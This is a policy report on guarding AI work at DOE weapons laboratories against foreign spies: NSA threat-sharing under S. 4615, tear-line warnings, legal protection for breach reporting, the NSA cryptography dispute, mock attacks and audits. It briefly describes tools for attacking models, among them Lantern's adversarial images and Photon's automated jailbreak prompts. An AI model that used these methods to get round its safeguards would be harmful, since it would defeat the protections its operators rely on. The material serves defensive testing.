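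The intruder's search terms include the internal name of a reactor project. The name appears nowhere in the alloy group's files or the researcher's email, so the intruder must have learned it somewhere else, and the centre opens a second inquiry.

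## Exchanging threat information with companies, agencies and allies

In the invented case, the intruder learned the reactor project's name. Evidence of how this happened may be in a university partner's email, the logs of a company whose model the reactor team uses, or a message the NSA intercepted. The centre cannot search any of these on its own.

AI companies hold the logs that show what people ask their models and which accounts look false. Intelligence agencies know more about what foreign services are after, but keep most of it secret to protect their sources. Universities and cloud firms run many of the accounts and servers through which an intruder could reach a laboratory, and some have few security staff. Companies also learn from failed attempts to infiltrate them. In December 2026 Nextgov/FCW reported that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives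 to get jobs there. A laboratory's contractors would benefit from knowing the false names those applicants used.

Some attacks can be detected only when organizations share what they have seen. If someone tries one wrong password at each of the 17 laboratories from the same internet address, each laboratory will take it for a typing mistake.

### The Senate's plan for an NSA pilot

Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would require the NSA's AI security centre to start a pilot programme within 180 days of the bill becoming law. For three years, the NSA could share intelligence about foreign spying, theft and sabotage with AI companies, individually or in groups. The NSA would set the entry conditions, which could include good security, an agreement to keep secrets, and enough staff with security clearances.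 Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity.

Under the bill, a member must be American, must develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure behind them, and must provide those services to an intelligence agency or the Pentagon. The committee's summary instead describes the members as frontier developers. A cloud company with a CIA contract would meet the bill's definition. The contractors that run the weapons laboratories might too, if they do AI work for those customers. A university group that supplies alloy simulations almost certainly would not, although an intruder may well begin with such a group.

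The secrecy rule could also keep a warning from a laboratory that needs it. A member may pass the intelligence only to other members and to intelligence agencies, unless the NSA expressly allows more. Suppose the NSA warns a company that someone is attacking the servers behind its model, and a laboratory outside the pilot uses that model. The company could not warn the laboratory without the NSA's permission. It could warn DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence because that office is part of the intelligence community, which is another reason to put the centre there.

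The bill would not require the NSA to share any particular warning, so the agency could comply by giving occasional briefings on things the companies already knew. It would have to report to Congress on the pilot's effectiveness 90 days before the pilot ends. If the briefings were useless, Congress might not find out until then.

### Five kinds of report

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence added a second channel in its August report on the bill. The committee directed the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI's Counterintelligence Division to write a joint strategy for briefing AI companies and researchers and collecting information from them. Companies and researchers would report voluntarily. The report lists five kinds of information. The examples here are invented.

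| What the agencies would ask about | Example that concerns a laboratory |
|---|---|
| A. Foreign adversaries' use of American AI for propaganda, hacking, weapons design or surveillance | Accounts linked to a foreign weapons institute question a chatbot about plutonium ageing |
| B. Threats from those countries, including signs of a break-in to a company's network, AI system or supply chain | A cloud firm finds an intruder on the servers that carry a laboratory's questions |
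| C. Secret or fraudulent access to take technology, including by distillation | One laboratory login collects a model's answers around the clock |
| D. Sabotage of an AI system, its data, software or computers | A volunteer finds altered code in a package that laboratories use |
| E. Other observations and emerging concerns about malicious foreign activity | A professor gets an oddly generous consulting offer |

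The last kind may be the most valuable for counter-intelligence, because recruitment often begins with something merely odd. This channel would also reach academic researchers, whom the NSA pilot mostly leaves out. Directions in a committee report are not legally binding, though agencies usually follow them.

Too many agencies may contact the same company. In June, Trump had already told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). With the NSA, CISA and DOE also involved, a company could receive five versions of one warning. A single coordinator, as in the quantum directive, would help too.

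### Where the bill stands

S. 4615 has been on the Senate's calendar since 20 May 2026. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July, with AI and counter-intelligence among its priorities (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*).

The annual defence bill is the most likely route into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence act as Division F. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so some intelligence act will probably pass. However, negotiators may drop Section 701, as they dropped the National Counterintelligence Center last year.

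Section 811 of S. 4615 would count companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as "foreign instrumentalities" in espionage law. Under that definition, prosecutors in Linwei Ding's case might have needed to prove only that he meant to help his own company in China. The bill would also create counter-intelligence offices in the Treasury and Commerce departments, similar to the one at DOE.

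A separate bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, concerns general security advice. Representative Moolenaar and colleagues from both parties introduced it in June 2025. It directs the NSA's centre to write a security "playbook" for advanced AI with advice from developers and the national laboratories, which know from experience which rules scientists will tolerate. A playbook can cover how to store weights, but it cannot keep a laboratory informed about who is currently trying to steal them. Section 701 also separates general guidance from threat information, since it forbids the pilot to set standards or best practices for AI.

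### How a warning should travel

A useful warning has to reach people without clearances and still protect the source. Intelligence agencies do this with a tear line: the secret part stands above the line, and the part below it can go to a wider audience. Section 701 lists tear lines among the methods the NSA could use. An invented example:

> **Secret.** A foreign service has bought the password of a technician at a university that works with three laboratories. It wants checkpoints of reactor-materials models. Our source works for the service.
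>
> **Tear line**
>
> **Unclassified.** Someone is using stolen university accounts to copy model checkpoints. Search your logs for logins since 1 March from the four attached addresses. Do not block the addresses before noon on Thursday. Report any match to the centre at any hour.

The lower part does not mention a source, but it could still expose one. If only six people in the foreign service know those four addresses, and every laboratory blocks the addresses in the same hour, the service will suspect that one of the six leaked them. Waiting until Thursday gives the laboratories time to find the addresses in their own logs, which would be another explanation for the block. But the accounts stay open in the meantime, so a laboratory must be free to cut off any account that is sending out protected files.

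Different parts of a warning can move at different speeds. The times below are illustrative targets.

| Information | Form | Readers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses, file fingerprints, stolen account names | A list that security software can load | Security teams, no clearance needed | 1 hour |
| How the intruder works and what to look for | One unclassified page | Laboratories, suppliers, university partners | 24 hours |
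| Who is responsible and what they want | Classified briefing | Two or three cleared people in each organisation | 3 days |
| How the agency knows | Not shared | Nobody outside the agency, with rare exceptions | None |

The first hour matters because of attacks like Vapor Panda's, which broke into about 140 organisations in 11 days, an average of about 13 a day. At that pace, an analyst who spends three days agreeing the wording of a perfect report may be too late to help about 39 victims.

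Sharing threat information quickly can also spread errors. A hurried list may include an internet address that thousands of innocent people share, and a laboratory that blocks it may lock out a whole university. Each entry therefore needs a confidence level and an expiry date, and the centre needs a quick way to withdraw incorrect entries.

Many of the people who need classified briefings have no clearance. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence favours faster clearances for leading AI companies and researchers, or one-time "read-ins", in which someone hears one secret without getting lasting access. A read-in suits the head of a small software company whose product an intruder is using, but it works less well if she then has to order an expensive repair and cannot tell her engineers why. Secret briefings should therefore include a sentence or two that the recipient may repeat.

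The centre should also tell people what happened to their reports, even if it can say only that a report matched others. A professor who reports a strange offer and hears nothing back may not report the next one.

### What protects a company that reports a breach

A company that reports a breach may lose customers, contracts and lawsuits. Suppose, for illustration, that it expects reporting to cost $5 million, and hiding the breach to cost $20 million if anyone finds out. If it puts the chance of discovery at 20%, the expected cost of hiding is only $4 million. Legal protection that cut the cost of reporting to $2 million would make reporting the cheaper choice. Many companies would report anyway, but their lawyers may well make a similar calculation.

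Under Section 701, information that a company shares would be exempt from public-records requests, and the company would not lose its trade secrets or legal privileges by sharing it. The section would not protect the company from lawsuits over the breach or bar regulators from using the report against it.

Congress addressed some of these fears in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies exchange signs of an attack with one another and with the government, and protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing. Companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat. It is less clear how the act applies to distillation, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Using fraudulent accounts probably goes beyond that, but quietly collecting answers as a paying customer may not.

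It is unclear whether the act is in force in December 2026. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November, at first only until the end of January. The stopgap spending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would move some expiry dates from 11 December 2026 to 19 March 2027, but a company's lawyers would need to check whether it covers this act. A company that has just found an intruder should not have to begin by working out whether the act is in force.

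In July 2025, the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where AI companies and the government could exchange warnings. Other industries, such as banking and electricity, have had such centers for years. It is unclear whether the AI center has begun work.

The centre should therefore rely mainly on contracts. DOE can require suppliers to report break-ins that affect a laboratory, and promise to use those reports only for defence and investigation. The promise would bind only DOE, so a supplier's other customers and its shareholders could still sue.

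### The cryptography dispute

Companies also need to trust the agency that receives their reports. The NSA announced on 8 December that it was working with AI companies against foreign spies, and added that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". Lotz reported that the agency also said the partnership allows American AI to "be developed at full speed with confidence".

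In its statement, the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. VandeHei, who had reported the request for a pause, wrote that it was unclear whether every company agreed. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had held back such research since October, that Google had almost stopped it in November, and that news of OpenAI's pause came out on 30 November. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The requests probably happened, but how much pressure lay behind them is not public.

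Part of this episode is a good example of sharing. After the companies' private warnings, the NSA publicly urged everyone at the start of December to upgrade their encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. It then issued specific guidance. All three companies welcomed this, according to VandeHei. OpenAI and Anthropic then said jointly that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards meant to resist quantum computers.

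Government agencies that help protect AI companies may also begin to censor them. The Straits Times reported that the NSA has considered giving researchers clearances, getting a first look at their findings, and limiting commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption with AI. VandeHei says the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government has handled the encryption problem well. But companies cannot easily challenge unpublished rules, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them equally.

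*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts say controls on research would harm national security. The headline objection in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) is that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The joint statement supports this objection. If two companies found weaknesses independently, a Chinese company may find them too, and a pause would then delay the people trying to repair the encryption. The best argument for a pause is that even six months would help if hospitals and banks used the time to upgrade and nobody else made the discovery first. The disagreement is largely about how far behind foreign researchers are, which outsiders cannot judge well.

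In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a defensive reason to want this, since it takes a leading part in the government's voluntary testing of models, but it also breaks codes and could use the models itself. Under Section 701 of the bill, only companies that already serve the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon can join, so a developer that refuses such work would not receive the warnings. The bill does, however, forbid the NSA to exclude a company for its political views or to choose members in a way that favours one competitor over another.

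This conflict arises again in Section 710 of S. 4615, which would have the NSA's director judge whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is good enough for flaws in AI. The government uses this process to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for spying. The NSA benefits from secret flaws, so its director is an odd choice to be the process's sole judge, although the director would have to report to Congress.

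The evidence shows that the NSA wants to warn companies, test their models and influence some of their research, but not that it has used threat warnings to force a company to do anything. The centre should keep these roles separate at the laboratories. Officials should not use a report about an intruder as a reason to stop the victim's research, and any request for a pause should be in writing, with a reason, an end date and the name of the official responsible. Putting requests in writing would slow officials down in an emergency, so a spoken request might be valid for 48 hours.

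### Feith's partnership and the case for critical infrastructure

David Feith's graduated partnership is one way to decide what to share with each company. The government shares more with companies whose work is more sensitive, and expects more of them in return. As an illustration, a university group might get public warnings and a telephone number. A company that supplies a laboratory would get unclassified summaries and have to report break-ins within 72 hours. A developer with model weights on a laboratory's machines would get classified briefings and have to accept staff checks and outside tests.

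This is more practical than giving 369 institutions the same secrets, but the best-defended companies would get the most help, while spies would target the least-defended ones. Large developers could also advertise their place in the highest group, and smaller rivals might never be able to afford the clearances. Grading companies by their access to laboratory systems instead of their size would reduce both problems. A five-person firm that can change code on a weapons laboratory's network belongs in the highest group, and DOE may have to pay for its security.

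A broader proposal is to name AI as critical infrastructure. The government recognises 16 critical sectors, including energy, communications and information technology, but AI has no sector of its own. Each sector has a lead agency and usually a council through which companies deal with the government. An AI sector would give companies an obvious place to report an attack and officials a clearer duty to help. The case is strongest for the data centres and models that laboratories and security agencies already depend on.

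One objection is that many of these companies already belong to the information technology sector, so a new sector might create more meetings without improving protection. Another is that "AI" covers a shop's chatbot as well as the model on Venado, and officials reading reports about both may miss the important one. Companies also have reason to fear that a designation meant to encourage information sharing will later bring regulation. Limiting the designation to systems whose loss would seriously damage national security would address most of these objections. It would not help much against an engineer recruited as a spy, because a sector's lead agency is seldom a counter-intelligence service.

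### Sharing with allies

Some of the laboratories' partners are abroad, and the American schemes are poorly suited to them. Section 701 is for American companies, and a member could not pass the intelligence it receives to a British university without the NSA's permission. Allied agencies have issued joint public advice on data poisoning and the AI supply chain, but secret warnings are harder to share. By custom, a service that receives a secret from an ally asks that ally before passing it on, which can take days.

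Nuclear information has stricter limits. American law allows officials to share weapons design data only under special agreements, such as the 1958 agreement with Britain. Under that agreement, the centre could discuss an altered warhead simulation with cleared British officials, but not with most other allies. It could still tell those allies how the intruder got in if the description contains no weapons data.

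If the false alloy simulations had come through a British partner's account, the centre could not itself interview the account holder. It would probably ask the FBI to approach MI5, and the university might hear nothing for a week while its account stayed open. The laboratory can close its own side of the account at once, but the centre should also agree in advance with close allies whom to call at night and which facts each side may pass to a university without further permission.

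## Testing the defences and judging the centre's work

Suppose the centre finds no spies in its first year, either because there were none or because it missed them. If officers initially saw a 40% chance that a foreign service had someone inside a protected project, and the centre catches 25% of such people within a year, their estimate should fall only to 33%. If the centre catches 80%, their estimate should fall to 12%.

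A year in which the centre finds no spies means little unless officers know how often it would notice one. They cannot work this out from past cases, because the centre's files leave out the spies it missed. They can estimate it by sending in people who pretend to be spies and counting how many the centre notices.

### Mock attacks, planted errors and drills

In a mock attack, a team with written permission tries to act as a foreign service would. A test of the alloy group might start with an ordinary collaborator's account, since a real thief could probably steal one, and end when the team copies a harmless file that looks like a checkpoint. Only a senior laboratory official, a lawyer and someone who can stop the test at any hour should know the date. They also need a list of the team's accounts and addresses so they can tell the team from a real intruder, who may appear during the test.

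Tests of buildings are more dangerous. A tester without a badge might try to follow staff through a door and attach a device to a server. Guards at weapons laboratories carry guns, so a supervisor on duty has to know about the test.

To test people, the team can pose as a recruiter and offer researchers consulting work. Five of the six sites examined most closely for the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) already sent their staff fake phishing emails. Such exercises usually track who clicks, but the centre should care more about who reports the message, because one early report can protect everyone else. The team should never use threats or mention anyone's family. Nobody should lose a job for failing a test, because staff would then hide their real mistakes.

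The centre can also plant a false copy of a model's weights in a folder where it does not belong and see whether anyone reports it. To test whether tampering can be detected, an engineer could prepare 20 copies of the alloy data on an isolated machine and alter ten of them. A second group then has to identify the altered copies. Without the clean copies, a group that called everything suspicious would get full marks. Afterwards the engineer destroys all 20 so that nobody trains a real model on them.

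In a restoration drill, staff rebuild the model and its service on spare machines from offline copies, without using the live network. They may discover that a backup is incomplete or that the only person who knew where the decryption key was kept has retired. A tabletop exercise is cheaper but would probably miss both problems.

Defenders sometimes cheat on security tests. In January 2004 DOE's inspectors reported that two guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of four mock assaults before the test, so the results were unreliable.

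### What the existing test facilities offer

Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research, founded in 2023, has the widest scope. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, it assesses hardware, software, data suppliers and human processes as well as models, and can simulate malware on a test network. Its two best-known tools, Lantern and Photon, attack models.

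Lantern is a tool for designing a single attack by hand. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) note in *Lantern* that researchers usually alter thousands of images and report the share that fool a model. A real attacker needs to fool the model only once, and can keep adjusting one image until it works. In their first example, the user tries to make a model mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. In the second, the standard attack on a face-recognition model leaves visible noise at higher strengths, and the user changes other settings to hide it. These demonstrations show how the tool works, but they don't test the security of any laboratory's system.

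Photon works on a much larger scale. It starts with published attacks, refines the ones that work and passes each success to its other attack programs. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, it can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour on the Frontier supercomputer, a task that might take human testers years. The laboratory has not published how many of those prompts succeed, but the speed is still useful. The center's director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that an assessment by people takes "months and months", while a user may need to deploy a model within a month.

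Livermore's Mjölnir test-bed assesses AI models that help to plan and run the energy system. Utilities, suppliers and laboratories can upload a model, measure how easily an attacker could make it misbehave or reveal private data, and compare it with other models. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced the service in April but gave no results.

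Section 704 of S. 4615 would add a research test-bed at the NSA's AI security centre. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants it open to companies and academics for security research, including tests of models before release. That would indirectly help laboratories that use companies' models.

A laboratory could use these facilities to find out whether an attacker can fool its model. It would still have to run its own tests to see whether guards check badges and scientists report strange job offers.

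### What thirty failed attacks prove

If each mock attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n attacks in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 attacks, this falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, 30 failures in a row rule out a success rate above about 10%, but they don't rule out a rate of 8%. Dividing three by the number of attacks gives nearly the same upper limit.

| Mock attacks, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
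|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If one of the 30 attacks succeeds, the limit rises to about 15%.

The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent and that real attackers choose their routes as the testers do. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Suppose there are ten routes to the alloy checkpoints. Nine of them let through one attack in 100, and the tenth, a supplier's maintenance connection, lets through 30 in 100. If the team tries each route three times, there is a 26% chance (0.99²⁷ × 0.7³) that all 30 attacks fail. The laboratory would then believe that attackers' success rate was below 10%, while a spy who had found the maintenance connection would get in 30% of the time.

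If three attacks on one route all fail, the success rate on that route could still be as high as 63%. The team should therefore use its first few attacks to look for the weakest route, direct most of the remaining attacks at it, and report each route separately. The combined results will not give a fair average success rate across routes, but that average is of little use to a defender.

Automated attacks have the same weakness. By the formula, 60,000 failed prompts would put the success rate below 0.005%, but many of those prompts may be variations on a few ideas. The testers' skill matters too. A hired team with two weeks can imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but its failure is poor evidence that a state with years to spend on one laboratory would also fail.

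Officers can also estimate how many misused accounts they miss by comparing two separate searches. Suppose alarms reveal ten misused accounts in a year, and threat hunters find eight, including four of those ten. If the hunters found the same share, 40%, of all misused accounts, there were about 20, and both searches missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because an intruder careful enough to avoid the alarms may also be good at avoiding the hunters.

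### Measures and how people could game them

The centre needs to track some figures regularly between tests, but staff can improve almost any figure without improving security. Doing this is more tempting at the laboratories because DOE pays their contractors performance fees.

| Measure | How to game it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a mock intruder | Leave out the intruders nobody noticed | Report the share missed next to the time |
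| Share of planted decoys reported | Plant obvious ones or warn colleagues | Have outsiders make and place them |
| Number of uncontrolled weight copies | Stop looking, or relabel a shared folder as controlled | Hide a few copies and see whether the count includes them |
| Time to revoke access | Start the clock late, or close the account but leave its AI agents running | Try the old credentials |
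| Share of alarms resolved | Close them unread, or make the system less sensitive | Have someone else reinvestigate a random sample |
| Research delayed or staff lost | Record a refused visitor as having withdrawn | Ask project leaders, people who left and applicants who gave up |

For example, if staff catch three mock intruders after one, two and three hours but never notice two others, the average detection time is two hours because it counts only the intruders who were caught.

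The last row of the table is included to protect the laboratory from an overcautious centre. A centre judged only on security would have reason to delay every project and refuse every visitor, so the same report should include the disruption it causes. Neither figure shows how much delay is acceptable, which is for the Secretary of Energy to decide.

Counting warnings sent or received is particularly unhelpful. DOE officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) that the volume of cyber threat indicators was causing fatigue, although auditors found no sign that this had reduced sharing. Measures also become less useful over time. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) announced that it had retired its own performance measures after years of meeting or beating them. The centre could likewise retire any target it has met easily for two years.

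### What auditors have found

Most public audits of DOE concern ordinary computer security, which is relevant to AI because model weights are also stored on ordinary computers. The DOE Office of Inspector General's evaluation for fiscal year 2024 covered 29 locations. At one, 58 of the 62 workstations tested had serious flaws in software its makers no longer supported. At another, auditors had found more than 510 weaknesses from missing updates on 10 of 15 servers, and a year later they found 660 on 17 of 18.

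None of the six sites examined most closely had effective controls against exfiltration. "Effective" is a high standard here, because a site must both apply its controls consistently and measure how well they work. Three of the six had consistent controls but did not meet that standard, and the other three lacked consistent controls. More worrying for counter-intelligence, one site had not separated the staff who control access from those who manage the audit trail, so an insider there might be able to erase the evidence.

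DOE is slow to fix such problems. It had carried out 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, and three sites asked auditors not to retest them because their repairs were unfinished. Auditors reported 33 findings the next year, 13 of them repeats, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026). Managers at two locations rejected nine of the 73 recommendations.

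This is partly because headquarters has limited control. Some sites take direction on cybersecurity from their local DOE office and resist the department's chief information officer, whose requests they call "unfunded mandates", according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). DOE also lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025. The laboratories would probably also resist the centre's requests for records unless their contracts required an answer and DOE paid for the work.

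The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) reported in May that DOE does not have a complete inventory of its information systems. Without one, DOE will find it hard to count the copies of a model. The office withheld the full audit because it contains sensitive information.

The counter-intelligence office has lapses of its own. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Management Concerns at the Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence* (2024) reports that about 43% of the office's secure rooms at headquarters had not had their accreditation renewed on time. Staff use these rooms to handle some of the government's most sensitive intelligence. Some renewals had been due since March 2020. Officials blamed a staff shortage, as a small team looked after more than 90 such rooms across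 the department. Inspectors did not report that anyone had stolen secrets from the rooms.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal departments for Congress. Its report *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that DOE's programme against insider threats still lacked seven required measures more than eight years after it began. Responsibility was split between the security office and the counter-intelligence office. DOE rewrote the programme's rules in December 2024 and put its analysis centre under a single official, and GAO has now closed five of its seven recommendations. Four of those closures rest on the new rules, and it is easier to check rules than to check whether the programme catches insiders. The proposed AI centre would have to agree with that official on who receives an alarm first, or responsibility would be split again.

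DOE's checks on foreign ties are also patchy. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) reviewed compliance with the order that bans staff from foreign talent programmes. Inspectors found faults in disclosures and quarterly reports, and the body that oversees the order had not followed it. In January 2026, the Inspector General's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026) called for formal procedures at the office that vets research for security risks.

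At the end of March 2026, DOE had not carried out 233 recommendations it had accepted from its inspector general. The table lists some of them, along with the two from GAO.

| Subject | Published | Still open in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider programme (GAO) | May 2023 | 2 of 7, both partly addressed |
| Unclassified cybersecurity at Los Alamos | August 2023 | 2 |
| Counter-intelligence office's secure rooms | December 2024 | 1 of 2 |
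| Foreign-government ties | August 2025 | 3 of 5 |
| Vetting of research | January 2026 | 2 of 2 |
| Unclassified cybersecurity, department-wide | March 2026 | 73 of 73 |

The March report was only three weeks old at the time, so its 73 open recommendations are not evidence of neglect. The two at Los Alamos are harder to excuse. Pressure from Congress's auditors may also be weak, because the main areas in GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) include weapons modernisation, environmental clean-up and energy security, but not counter-intelligence.

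### Oversight and appeals

DOE's inspector general is the best first overseer for the centre, because that office can demand records and has already inspected the department's counter-intelligence work. But it can be slow. The inspection of the secure rooms began with an anonymous complaint in September 2022, and the report came out 27 months later. The office also lacked a permanent head for at least part of 2025 and 2026, when an assistant inspector general filled in. An acting head may find it harder to confront the energy secretary, although the office reported no interference from the department in the six months to March 2026.

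The same anonymous complainant objected that contractors were inspecting the counter-intelligence programme. The DOE Office of Inspector General confirmed this but found that DOE's policy allowed it and that federal officials supervised the work. The AI centre should have a stricter rule that bars anyone who works for it or hopes to win its next contract from inspecting it.

The intelligence committees of Congress can receive classified information and cut budgets, but they depend heavily on what officials choose to tell them. The inspector general should therefore directly send them the results of every mock attack, including the failures. A small panel of cleared scientists and a civil-liberties lawyer could review the centre's effect on staff and check whether its inquiries fall mostly on people of one ancestry.

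Overseers also need employees who are willing to talk. In the six months to March 2026, the DOE Office of Inspector General closed 43 whistleblower matters, 42 by letter and one with a report that confirmed retaliation against a whistleblower. These figures do not show whether the 42 letters were fair. S. 4615 would give inspectors general seven days to tell intelligence whistleblowers how to contact Congress securely. The Senate Intelligence Committee rejected an amendment on whistleblowers' rights by nine to eight.

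A wrongly accused employee needs a quicker remedy than an audit. Someone who loses a DOE security clearance gets written reasons, can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and can then appeal. Courts seldom overrule the final decision, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that judging who can be trusted with secrets is mainly a task for the executive branch. A visiting scientist without a clearance may get no hearing when a laboratory closes their account.

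The centre could offer everyone the following procedure, with illustrative deadlines:

1. Within five working days of restricting someone's access, the centre gives written reasons, leaving out only what would expose a source or a live inquiry.
2. The employee stays on full pay and has 30 days to answer.
3. A reviewer from outside the centre and the laboratory sees all the evidence and decides within another 30 days.
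4. If the employee wins, the laboratory restores access, and the centre sends a correction to everyone it told about the suspicion.

The hardest part is handling secret evidence that the accused cannot see. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearances who see the evidence and argue for the accused. This is better than having nobody challenge the evidence, but once advocates have seen it, they generally cannot discuss the case with their client, who may be the only person able to explain a suspicious meeting.

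The illustrative charter has a related flaw, because the centre deletes a cleared person's file after a year. Someone who learns of the inquiry later, perhaps after losing a promotion, would have no file to support an appeal. The year should start when the centre tells the person about the inquiry.

A correction may also come too late if the suspect's name has leaked. In 2006, seven years after Wen Ho Lee lost his job, the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks about him. The centre should therefore record everyone who learns a suspect's name, so that the inspector general knows whom to question first if it appears in a newspaper.
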